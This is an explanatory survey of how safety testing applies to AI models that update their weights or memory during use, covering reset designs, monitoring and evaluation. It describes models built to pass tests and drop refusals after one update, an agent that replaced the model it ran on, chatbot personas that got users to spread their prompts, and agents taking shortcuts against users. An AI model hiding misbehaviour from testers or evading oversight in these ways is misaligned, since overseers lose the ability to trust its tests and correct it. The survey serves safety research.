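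Another approach is to divide the model into a stable part and a part that may change, such as a frozen base with an adapter. Fan and colleagues' software does a modest version of this by blocking edits to the table of token vectors, the final normalisation and the output layer. But the model's answers come from both parts together. A frozen base would protect the model's refusals only if they depended on the base alone, and it is not clear how a developer could arrange that. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post suggests adapters with as many parameters as the model itself, to give learning enough room, but with an adapter that large the stable part would guarantee very little.

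Logs of updates would record what the system learned from, how it updated and what changed. Fan and colleagues' method has an advantage over gradient steps here, because each change is a few lines of code that an operator can read, compare with earlier ones and undo "like a commit" in a software project. But reading a change doesn't reveal its effects. Anyone can understand "add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers", yet nobody could tell from that line that, on the new problems, 439 answers would be right only with the edit and 182 only without it, or how the model would respond to a dangerous request. Reading logs is also slow. Fan and colleagues went through all 573 code runs from nine sessions to make sure that the models hadn't looked at files they shouldn't, which is feasible for an experiment but not for a service with a million sessions a day. They closed off the workspace in the later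 version.

Rollback means saving checkpoints and returning to one when something goes wrong. An early session in the same study shows how it can fail. The model decided to withdraw its edit and put the code for doing so in its last message. The software did not run code in last messages, so the rejected edit stayed on disk. In a deployed system, that edit might have gone into use unless someone compared the running weights with the tested ones. Removing one bad update from the middle of a long series is harder. The system computed every later update from weights that already contained the bad one, so subtracting it does not give the model that would have existed without it. The operator can instead return to the last good checkpoint, if they can identify it, but this loses everything learned since.

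The operator can also test the model again before keeping an update, though Chan doubts continual testing because of the resources it requires. The check in the self-rewriting study measured only one skill and allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each of 512 answers, or up to about 2 million tokens per edit for the edited model alone. A full safety suite would need far more.

A gate that tests each update before keeping it can also fail for statistical reasons. Suppose a system tries 100 edits that do nothing and keeps any that beats the base model by two standard errors. Each has about a 2.3% chance of passing by luck, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. Small losses can also get through. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each update lowers the true rate by 0.1 points. A test with 500 requests has a standard error of about 0.4 points,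 which is too imprecise to detect the drop from one version to the next, yet after 50 updates the model refuses only 94%. Comparing every candidate with the base model would reveal the loss by then. The numbers are invented, but the examples show that a gate needs a fixed reference point and a strict rule about how often the system may try. Most safety properties are harder to score than mathematics, and designing a gate for them is still an open problem.

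Periodic release is closest to what developers do now. The weights stay frozen between releases while the system gathers experience as text. The developer then trains the useful part of that text into the next version and runs the full set of tests on it. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines a cycle of three to four months. The continual learning sequence describes a much faster variant, in which a model that updates its weights would get a little character training (training meant to instil stable values) every day before it went back into service. Developers still lack a dependable way to choose which experiences to train into the weights and to add them without damaging what was already there. The experiments on invented facts suggest that this is difficult even for single sentences.

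All these limits have the same problem. Teaching a model to understand a new field would change its capabilities, which are what the original tests measured. A distance limit tight enough to keep those tests valid would probably exclude the learning that Byrnes has in mind, and a developer who loosened the limit to allow that learning would have to test the model as a new one.

| Design | What lasts after a task | What testers can check | What the operator can undo |
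|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode reset | Nothing in the weights | The starting weights, once for all episodes | All weight changes, automatically |
| Frozen weights with text notes | The notes | The weights, and the notes by reading them | Any single note |
| Weight changes within limits | Updates that pass the gate | Each kept version, at the cost of a new round of tests | Everything since a saved checkpoint; single updates only with difficulty |
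| Self-rewriting, as Fan and colleagues built it | One edit, until another replaces it | The edited model before use (so far for accuracy only) | The whole edit, by returning to the base weights |
| Periodic release | What the developer trains into the next version | Each version in full | A whole release |

A provider could combine several of these approaches by letting the model adapt during a task, resetting it afterwards to the latest approved version, and replacing that version only after a candidate passes a full set of tests and a person approves it. The safety claim would then apply to the approved version.

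## Whether tests of the base model cover the adapted model during an episode

During an episode, the user gets answers from the adapted weights θ', which nobody tested. The reset to θ comes after those answers, so it protects only the next user. If a few gradient steps on harmless text could undo a refusal that testers had confirmed for θ, the test results would apply to each episode only until its first update.

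How much this matters depends on how far a small update can change a model's behaviour. In theory there is no limit, and in experiments the damage has ranged from almost none to the model losing nearly all of its refusals.

### Models that answer alike and update differently

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML paper by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), studies what testers can learn about an updated model by questioning the original and reading its answers. Most safety tests use this method, called black-box testing. The paper defines alignment using a list O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model must not give. A model is aligned if it gives none of these answers, and robustly aligned for a dataset V if it still gives none of them after one gradient step of any size on V.

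They prove that, for any O and V apart from a few degenerate cases, a model can be aligned without being robustly aligned, and that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose the last stage of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

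(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

so a network with the weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ gives the same answer to every question as the original. But a gradient step changes the two matrices separately, and the size of each change depends on the other matrix.

Two models that give the same outputs can respond very differently to the same training step. Suppose each model outputs w₂ × w₁ × x. The first has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the second has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x, so no test of their outputs before training can tell them apart. Each then trains for one step, with a learning rate of 0.1, on an example whose input is 1 and whose correct output is 0. With the usual squared loss, the gradient for each weight is the error, here 1, times the other weight. In the first model, both weights fall to 0.9, and the output for an input of 1 falls from 1 to 0.81. In the second, w₁ barely changes, w₂ falls from 0.1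 to −0.9, and the output falls from 1 to about −9.

A model can hide more misbehaviour when its weights are matrices rather than single numbers. Bakman and colleagues show that someone who knows V can choose A so that one step on V makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question. They can do this for m questions at once if the hidden layer has more than m + 1 units, so the amount of misbehaviour a model can hide may grow in proportion to its width.

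The proof covers only one gradient step on the last two layers with squared loss, though Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other losses. It also requires the model to make some error on V, because otherwise the gradient is zero. More importantly, the theorem shows that fragile models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Building a fragile model on purpose

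Bakman and colleagues then made fragile versions of two open models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. They did not use the matrix A. Instead, they trained each model on a loss with two terms:

L(θ; safe answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); unsafe answers)

The first term rewards the model for refusing harmful requests with its current weights. The second rewards it for complying with them after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. TTT-E2E trains its starting weights in a similar way, but for a useful purpose.

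The table gives results on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that were not used in the training. It shows the share of responses that an automatic judge rated safe before and after a single gradient step. The columns differ in the data used for that step.

| Model | Before | After the 32 Alpaca examples | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly (another instruction set) | After school mathematics |
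|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. Bakman and colleagues got similar results for honesty and privacy. One step cut the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%, because the model began to give false answers. The step also made the model reveal facts about invented authors that it had previously withheld completely.

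The trigger mostly failed when the update used mathematics problems, which look very different from the Alpaca examples. It also failed at the smallest of three step sizes, 0.00001. Models trained for that step size either did badly on the tests before the update or did not change after it.

Bakman and colleagues attached adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 to the 3-billion-weight Llama and trained each to hide random token sequences that the model would output only after an update. The largest number of sequences an adapter could hide rose roughly in proportion to its rank. Because the experiment varied the number of trainable weights and did not compare small models with large ones, it gives less support than it might seem to the claim that larger models can hide more. For a provider that updates only an adapter, though, the adapter's size may matter more than the model's size.

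Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that they built these models to fail, and say it is an open question whether such fragility arises in ordinary training. A company that builds its service on someone else's base model might still worry about deliberate sabotage. For everyone else, the theorem shows only that θ passing every test does not guarantee that θ' is safe. The original models in the table are better evidence about ordinary cases. Llama hardly changed after one step, but Mistral lost between 0.1 and 6.6 points, depending on the data, so even an unmodified model can lose some refusals in a single harmless update.

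### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Test-time training usually takes more than one step, so studies of short fine-tuning runs are a closer comparison. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and versions of each with extra safety training, and fine-tuned them all on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 0% to 7% of the harmful requests in a standard test. After five passes through the examples (25 gradient steps on all the weights), they complied with 60% to 86%.

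One explanation for such losses is that a few examples in the harmless data happen to conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with the safety training. This reduced the damage in most cases, but harmful compliance still exceeded 52% in every version of the model they tried.

Harmful compliance was much lower after adapter training than after full fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues trained only a rank-32 adapter on the same 100 examples, harmful compliance ended between 0.1% and 24.5%, and for the two models without extra safety training it was lower than before. With 5,000 examples it rose to between 9% and 59%. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered the standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, while the adapter left it at 68.2%. Part of the gap in refusals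 may therefore reflect the greater loss of general ability under full fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to the last layers of the network. The fine-tuned model still represented a harmful request as something to refuse, but the signal for complying had become stronger in the final layers. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports the same pattern in models that process sound. Harmless fine-tuning suppressed their refusals, though they could still detect harm.

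This matters for the design of test-time training because TTT-E2E updates MLP layers in the last quarter of the network, and Saka's writable matrices are there too. The results reported for both systems cover prediction, recall and general ability, so it would be worth measuring refusals as well.

Guo and colleagues also found that a few safety examples could repair the damage. Ten brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. A provider might therefore mix a few refusals into the data for every update, though Guo and colleagues did not test whether this would prevent the damage.

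*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports less encouraging results for adapters. Fine-tuning with an ordinary adapter on school mathematics problems caused a substantial loss of refusals in two models with 2 and 8 billion weights, though a smaller loss than harmful data caused. The paper's own method, which is meant to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, kept more of them. However, it seems to lower mathematics scores. In an experiment with harmful data and a different model, the model scored 63.5% on mathematics with this method and 72.5% with an ordinary adapter.

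Antonelli and colleagues found that test-time training on the user's prompt alone raised the average rate of harmful compliance from 4% to 17%, counting a prompt if any of ten answers was harmful. The rate barely changed for the largest models.

None of these experiments closely matches a working agent. Wang and colleagues' coding agent takes about 60 gradient steps in its longest attempts, compared with about 20 in Guo and colleagues' short adapter run. But its rank-8 adapter is smaller, and it trains on notes about software bugs, whereas Alpaca consists of requests followed by helpful answers. Training on a hundred examples of doing what the user asks might weaken refusals more than training on notes does. The fine-tuning studies also leave out the largest models, and Guo and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to them.

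### Why a prompt is only partly comparable

Someone defending resets could answer that θ already behaves differently after every prompt. A user who pastes in fifty pages or argues with the model for an hour changes what it does next, and evaluators accept this without asking for new tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current models already lose ability and refuse less reliably over long sessions. On this view, adapted weights that are discarded at the end of an episode are a temporary state of the system, like a context.

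The comparison works against anyone who demands that a model's behaviour stay constant throughout an episode, since no chatbot meets that standard.

But it fails when we ask what the tests cover. Testers who try a thousand prompts on θ, including long conversations and attempts to trick it, are sampling the function that users will query. The sample may be poor, but a user could get any answer in it. No prompt to θ can produce an answer from θ'. In the example with single numbers, the two models agree on every possible input until one of them takes a training step.

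Weight changes are also harder to inspect than context and can last longer within an episode. A provider can read and filter the context, and text has no direct effect once it leaves the window, but updates that TTT-E2E makes on the first page of a book can still affect its output on the last.

Developers could narrow the gap through training. Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse with its current weights, but using refusals as the targets in the second term of Bakman and colleagues' loss would teach it to keep refusing after an update. Bakman and colleagues mention an existing defence built on a similar principle, but also later work showing that attackers can get round such defences by adapting to them. This is a serious problem where attackers choose the training data, but it may matter less for a provider that controls the update rule and wants protection from accidents.

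### Testing the base model and the update rule together

The safety argument for resets still holds in a narrower form if testers treat θ and its update rule T together as one fixed procedure. They can then run whole episodes, including the updates, and record whether anything harmful happens at any point.

Because of the reset, every episode starts from the same weights and applies the same procedure to a new task, so testers can estimate the procedure's failure rate by running many episodes. Suppose 3,000 test episodes all pass. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of that would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Without resets, the thousandth episode starts from weights that depend on the 999 before it, so a single run of 1,000 episodes gives the testers only one observation of how the thousandth behaves.

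The theorem covers only testers limited to querying θ, so it does not rule out testing the adapted model. Testers who have the update rule can apply the update and query the resulting model. They would have caught Bakman and colleagues' fragile models immediately, provided their test episodes included ordinary instructions. If the episodes had contained only mathematics problems, the fragile Llama would have looked almost as safe after the update as before it. Test episodes have to cover the kinds of data the system will train on in use, as well as the kinds of question users will ask.

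The update rule also has to stay the same. The fragile models depended on the step size, and Zhao and colleagues found large differences between schedules with the same number of updates. A provider that changes the learning rate, the adapter's rank or the update frequency has changed the procedure and should test again, even if θ is identical bit for bit. A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks does not bound what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker deliberately picks the worst episodes, so testers need to measure that case separately.

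Most episodes don't show whether the adapted model would refuse a dangerous request, since few users who want a bug fixed also make one. Testers can copy the adapted weights partway through an episode, run the refusal tests on the copy and then delete it, without affecting the episode.

Developers should test the adapted model several times per episode. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2023) showed that models trained on a series of tasks with common methods forget a good deal when a new task begins and then partly recover, a pattern the researchers call the stability gap. They suggest that it had gone unnoticed because researchers usually tested at the end of each task. If refusals drop and recover in the same way, a test at the end of the episode would miss the period when the model was unsafe.

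### Trajectory evaluation and its two obstacles

Pacchiardi and colleagues have worked out a general version of this kind of testing, which they call trajectory evaluation. They describe a learning system by its behavioural profile, which consists of its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses). The profile changes as the system learns, and the path of those changes is a trajectory. They want evaluators to map the profiles a system can reach, estimate the probability of reaching each, and forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

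The mapping would take place in sandboxes, controlled environments where evaluators run many copies of the system through long series of interactions. Some inputs would be scripted, and others would come from simulated users who react to the system's answers. In some runs, the system would choose its own next step, as an agent does. The evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals to test the system's current profile. They would then use these records to train a monitor that predicts the system's later profile from its present state and upcoming inputs, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

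Pacchiardi and colleagues propose such monitors partly because existing ones can become outdated as the system changes. For example, developers tune a monitor of a model's written reasoning on the released model, so it may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss kinds of failure that appeared after an update. The same could happen to a monitor tuned on θ that watches θ'.

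Trajectory evaluation is difficult partly because small differences between episodes can grow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually become useless even if the forecaster knows the governing equations exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that learning systems may behave like this. As an invented example, if two episodes differ in behaviour by 0.1% at the start and the difference doubles every five updates, it reaches 6.4% after 30 updates, and a test episode is still a fair guide to a similar episode in use. After 50 updates the difference is about 100%, and the test episode is no guide. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would delay this by only about 17 updates. A reset helps because every episode starts from identical weights, so only the inputs can differ, and the episode may end before the resulting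 differences have grown large.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states that it settles into and tends to stay in. The stuck agent that trained on its own repetitions in Wang and colleagues' experiments may be an example. Which attractor a system reaches can depend on where it starts and what inputs it receives. If every trajectory in the sandbox ends well, the system may be safe, or the evaluators may not have tried the rare inputs that lead to a worse attractor. A reset takes the system out of a bad attractor when the episode ends, but it can't prevent the system from falling into the same one in a later episode.

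For both obstacles, a single bad trajectory proves that the problem exists, but no finite number of good ones can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to evaluate, for example with update rules that make similar states converge over time, or circuit-breakers that pause learning when the monitor can no longer predict where the learning is heading. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, so that it stays within the span over which forecasts are reliable. Resetting the weights after each episode is the simplest such limit, as long as episodes are short.

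### Longer episodes

AI agents are taking on longer tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that METR's 50% time horizon is how long people need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's uncertainty range for the last figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, the newsletter *Faster, Please!* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, or two working days, and included METR's caution that such measurements are noisy.

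*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

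People disagree about what the horizons imply for real work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI completes inside companies. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had predicted. Fithian cautions that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as those that take 30, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

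A time horizon also doesn't give the length of an episode, since an agent might finish in one hour a task that takes a person two days, or might work on it for a week. Drift depends on the number of updates. Suppose an agent issues one command a minute and, like the one Wang and colleagues built, takes two gradient steps after every five commands. Suppose also that testers have 1,000 hours of agent time and every test episode passes. The last column gives the highest failure rate per episode that they could not rule out with 95% confidence.

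| Length of episode | Updates | Gradient steps | Test episodes in 1,000 hours | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 4 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 24 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 8 hours | 96 | 192 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 3 days | 864 | 1,728 | 13 | 21% |

Drift makes the seventieth hour of an episode different from the first, and in 1,000 hours of testing with three-day episodes, the testers would have seen a seventieth hour only 13 times. If the risk were the same in every hour, they would learn as much about each hour of use from 1,000 hours of testing, however long the episodes were.

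The agent's gradient steps can be roughly compared with those in the adapter experiments by Guo and colleagues. After their 100-example run, which took about 20 steps, harmful compliance was at most 24.5%, and in most cases under 5%. After their 5,000-example run, which took nearly 800 steps, it was between 9% and 59%. In this example, an agent would pass 20 steps within an hour and 800 on its second day. Its learning rate and training text would be different, so the percentages don't transfer. Still, an adapter that looks harmless in an hour-long test may not be harmless on the second day.

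Difficult tasks make drift worse. Wang and colleagues saw it build up on failed attempts, and a model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon.

A provider could set a maximum number of updates per episode, test episodes up to that maximum, and force a reset whenever an agent reaches it. The safety claim would then state the limit, for example that testers examined the model together with its update rule for up to 100 updates. A three-day task would become a series of shorter episodes, and the agent would need notes to carry its work from one to the next.

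## What carries over after the weights are restored

An agent that must reset every hundred updates needs notes to continue its work, and restoring the weights does not erase them. An episode can also affect later ones through the optimizer's averages of past gradients, the running statistics that some models keep of their inputs, and the computations that the serving software caches. The system may also have changed files, code or people's minds, and the developer may train the next version on its logs. Engineers can completely clear the optimizer state, the statistics and the caches, but they have much less control over the rest.

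### Optimizer state, running statistics and caches

A plain gradient step uses only the current gradient. Many systems use an optimizer called Adam instead, which also keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction for the early steps, one update with gradient g is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

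W ← W − ηm/√v

Suppose one user's episode leaves m = 1 and v = 1 for some weight, and the provider restores the weight but not the averages. The next user's data gives that weight a gradient of zero, so it should not move. But m is now 0.9, and the weight moves by about 0.9η in the direction the previous user's data pushed it. If the gradient stays at zero, the leftover average moves the weight by about 9η in total before it fades. Starting a new optimizer for every episode prevents this.

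Running statistics are mainly a problem for image classifiers, many of which contain batch normalization layers that rescale signals using a stored mean and variance. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes methods that replace the stored values with values from the current images. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023), the statistics start at the original model's values and change with every batch. Gradient steps do not set these statistics, so a script that restores only the trainable weights would leave them unchanged. A classifier that had adapted to fog would then start on clear images with its statistics still set for fog. Language models normally rescale each token separately and keep no such statistics.

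Caches matter more for language models. The attention layers compute a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the software stores them to avoid computing them again. Providers often reuse the stored vectors for other requests that begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. If the adapted weights θ' computed the vectors and the provider restores θ without emptying the cache, the next answer comes partly from θ'. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, makes emptying the cache optional when an operator changes the weights. According to its documentation, tokens in the context may otherwise still reflect the old weights. vLLM has separate commands for clearing its caches of vectors for shared openings, of media such as images, and of encoder outputs, and its server does not check whether clearing the media cache worked. PSRL's *KV Cache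 Management*, the documentation of another software library, describes keeping the cache but tagging each entry with the model version that computed it, so that the software can skip entries from other versions.

In a question on vLLM's user forum, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a user reports that after one request produced endless repetition, other requests with the same opening text did too. Changing the opening slightly stopped the repetition. The user suspected that the cache was spreading the fault but had not confirmed it, and the report doesn't involve a change of weights.

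### What experience leaves in the weights alone

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) cleared several of these channels to isolate what earlier training leaves in the weights. Plasticity here means how fast a model learns from further training.

The first experiment used pairs of identical copies of a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Each copy trained for 64 updates on a text game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward when it answered B and then A, and rarely otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz took this design from experiments on learned helplessness, in which one dog could end its electric shocks and a second dog received the same shocks but could not stop them.

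Schulz then removed everything except the weights that might carry the experience forward. He cleared the prompt, so that neither copy could read its own history, and gave each a fresh Adam optimizer. He also standardized the scale of the weights by dividing each hidden unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but removes a difference that can affect how fast it trains. (This was the difference between the two toy models that answered alike but updated differently.)

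Both copies then learned a new version of the game. The copies whose rewards had depended on their own answers gained 4.02 percentage points more in expected net reward than their twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they did better in all eight pairs. Because those copies had also practised different answers from their twins, Schulz ran a second experiment in which both twins trained on identical answers written in advance and received the same number of rewards, but only one twin's rewards followed a rule. That twin learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average.

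So a short experience can change the weights in a way that persists with a new prompt and a new optimizer, though restoring θ would remove the change. The difference was also hard to detect from the copies' current answers. On two of the four answer sequences in the first experiment, the faster learners started behind their twins, so anyone comparing those answers would have picked the slower learner. These were small models playing artificial games, and Schulz trained only part of each network, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial model. But comparing answers is not a complete check of a reset for a model that trains again in every episode.

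### Checking that a reset is complete

A complete technical reset has to clear at least the following.

| What to clear | Effect if it stays | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted weights and adapters | θ' answers the next user | Compare a hash of the weights in memory with the tested release, and list the attached adapters |
| Optimizer averages and step count | Early updates follow the last user's data | Confirm that both start at zero |
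| Running statistics | Inputs go through the last episode's scaling | Include the statistics in the hash |
| Cached computations | Part of the answer comes from θ' | Compare answers with the cache on and off |
| Context | The model reads the last user's text | Confirm that the session contains only the standard instructions |

A hash of the weights doesn't cover caches, so the developer should also compare outputs on a fixed list of prompts. One of vLLM's examples includes a crude version of this check. It loads random weights, generates gibberish from a list of prompts, copies in trained weights, and generates from the same list again to see whether the text makes sense. This would catch a failed copy but not a slightly adapted model.

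A finer comparison needs exactly repeatable outputs, but outputs often vary because the numbers can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together. vLLM's *RLHF Async New APIs* turns on a setting that removes this dependence. On one type of hardware, it also fixes the random seed, processes one request at a time and switches off the cache for shared openings. Copying all of these settings would test the weights well but not the cache, so it is better to run the list with the cache on and again with it off. Comparing next-token probabilities is also more sensitive than comparing text, because a small change in the probabilities often leaves the chosen words the same.

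These checks could be combined into one experiment. The developer runs an episode with distinctive data, resets the system, and gives the same prompts to it and to a system newly started from θ. Both systems then make the same few updates on the same new data and answer the prompts again. If their answers differ at either point, some state survived the reset. The second comparison would detect leftover optimizer averages, which have no effect until the model trains again.

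A reset loads whatever the stored copy of θ contains. If someone has overwritten that copy, a hash computed from that file will still match the weights in memory. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the security company Irregular, describes experiments in which an agent doing routine maintenance replaced the model it ran on. The stored copy and its reference hash therefore belong where no agent can write to them.

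### Changed behaviour with frozen weights

A system that resets its weights but keeps its notes starts each episode like an agent whose weights never change. Researchers have measured how the behaviour of such agents changes as their memory grows.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drop in refusals. A coding agent built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights worked on a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the strategies in its context, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or changed its weights. More than half of the requests it no longer refused still failed, so the drop in refusals overstates the practical harm.

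Shao and colleagues also gave seven models histories of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Some histories suggested a shortcut, such as offering refunds because refunds had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time took the action that had worked before, even though this went against the interests of the user or the company. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure measures how easily a misleading record sways a model, not how often such records arise.

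In a before-and-after comparison, a change in the work can also look like a change in the agent. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated over time both for this agent and for one with no memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

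The researchers built a memory from the first 200 interactions in a series, then the first 400, and so on, and asked the agent the same 40 questions each time. The agent could read the memory but not add to it. They also generated an answer to each question without memory, and counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from something stored. They tested eight types of memory on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registry, each with about 4,000 harmless interactions, and on real Enron email.

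Violations generally rose as the memory grew. With designs that search widely through old material, the rate reached 30% to 50% in the invented workplaces. With a short-term memory that favours recent items, the rate stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. Shuffling the interactions weakened the trend for some designs but didn't remove it, so the stored content mattered more than its order. The questions were a stress test, chosen because at least one design had failed on them in a pilot run. On a random set of questions, violations also rose with memory size, but the rates were lower.

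In one failure, two legitimate emails said that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The memory system summarized these amounts as a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee that she would receive £20,000, which no email had promised.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend in agents that keep their memory in plain text files. They tested 20 programming tasks on two agent platforms, with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes in memory, and counted how often the agent exposed a planted password or key. Exposures became more frequent as the notes grew longer in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other, so a result for a model on one platform may not hold on another.

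Memory can also make a model less accurate. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral dilemmas with widely agreed answers, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation in its context, and 41.2% of the time when it had notes stored by Mem0, a commercial memory product, instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. On science questions the effect was small, and GPT-5.2 never switched more than 4% of the time. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the memory products save short extracts of what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections.

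Remembered preferences can affect tasks where they don't belong. An agent might remember that a user hates waiting and then set too short a time limit on an important search. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models on 105 scenarios designed to provoke this. The models chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases with such memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

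An agent with memory would still fail in some cases without it. *PersistBench* (2026) reran its test of excessive agreement on five models with the memories removed. The failure rate fell substantially but still averaged about 30%. Some of these failures may come from the automatic judge, which could see the stored beliefs even when the model couldn't.

An agent's memory can also outlast its model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that operators routinely upgrade or replace an agent's model while keeping the memory. A new model may pass all its tests with an empty memory, then start work with months of notes that an older model wrote.

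### Files, people and training logs

A coding agent's work is meant to last, so a reset must not undo it. If the agent writes a function with a security hole, the hole is still there the next day, and the restored model may call the function or copy its style. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models of 2025 wrote and later reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in more than 76% of the test cases. If the agent also uses test-time training on the repository at the start of each task, the code it wrote yesterday with θ' becomes part of today's training data, and the earlier episode affects the weights again through the files.

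People also remember what a model told them. A user who accepted bad medical advice in one session brings the belief to the next, and may repeat it to others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites observations by Adele Lopez of chatbot characters, known as "spiral personas", that encouraged users to call them up in new chats. The post reports that they also got users to share the prompts that summon them and to publish descriptions of them online. The chatbots had little or no lasting memory, so the characters carried over through their users.

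Text that people publish can end up in a later model's training data, and a provider's own logs can get there more directly. If a developer trains on records of use, as Cursor does with data from users of its coding assistant, then what θ' wrote in many separate episodes can shape the next θ. In that case, the resets would only delay the carry-over until the next release.

Training a later release on logged answers might make it less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models before and after training on data or tasks that the models had generated themselves, and safety scores fell in every case. In two models checked every ten steps over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. A developer who filters the logs and runs full safety tests on each release faces less risk than those experiments suggest, because the tests come after the training and could catch a decline. It would also help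 to record which weights produced each answer, so that the developer could leave out answers from adapted weights. vLLM lets an operator attach such a label to its output but does not check that the label is right.

### Reading, editing and deleting what remains

Supporters of text memory can reply that people can at least inspect and correct notes, files and logs. There is good evidence that correction works. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' experiments admitted their mistake after the assistant challenged it, the rate at which models using Mem0 switched to wrong answers on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate memories also helped models correct their own wrong answers to moral questions, which they did in 72% to 87% of cases.

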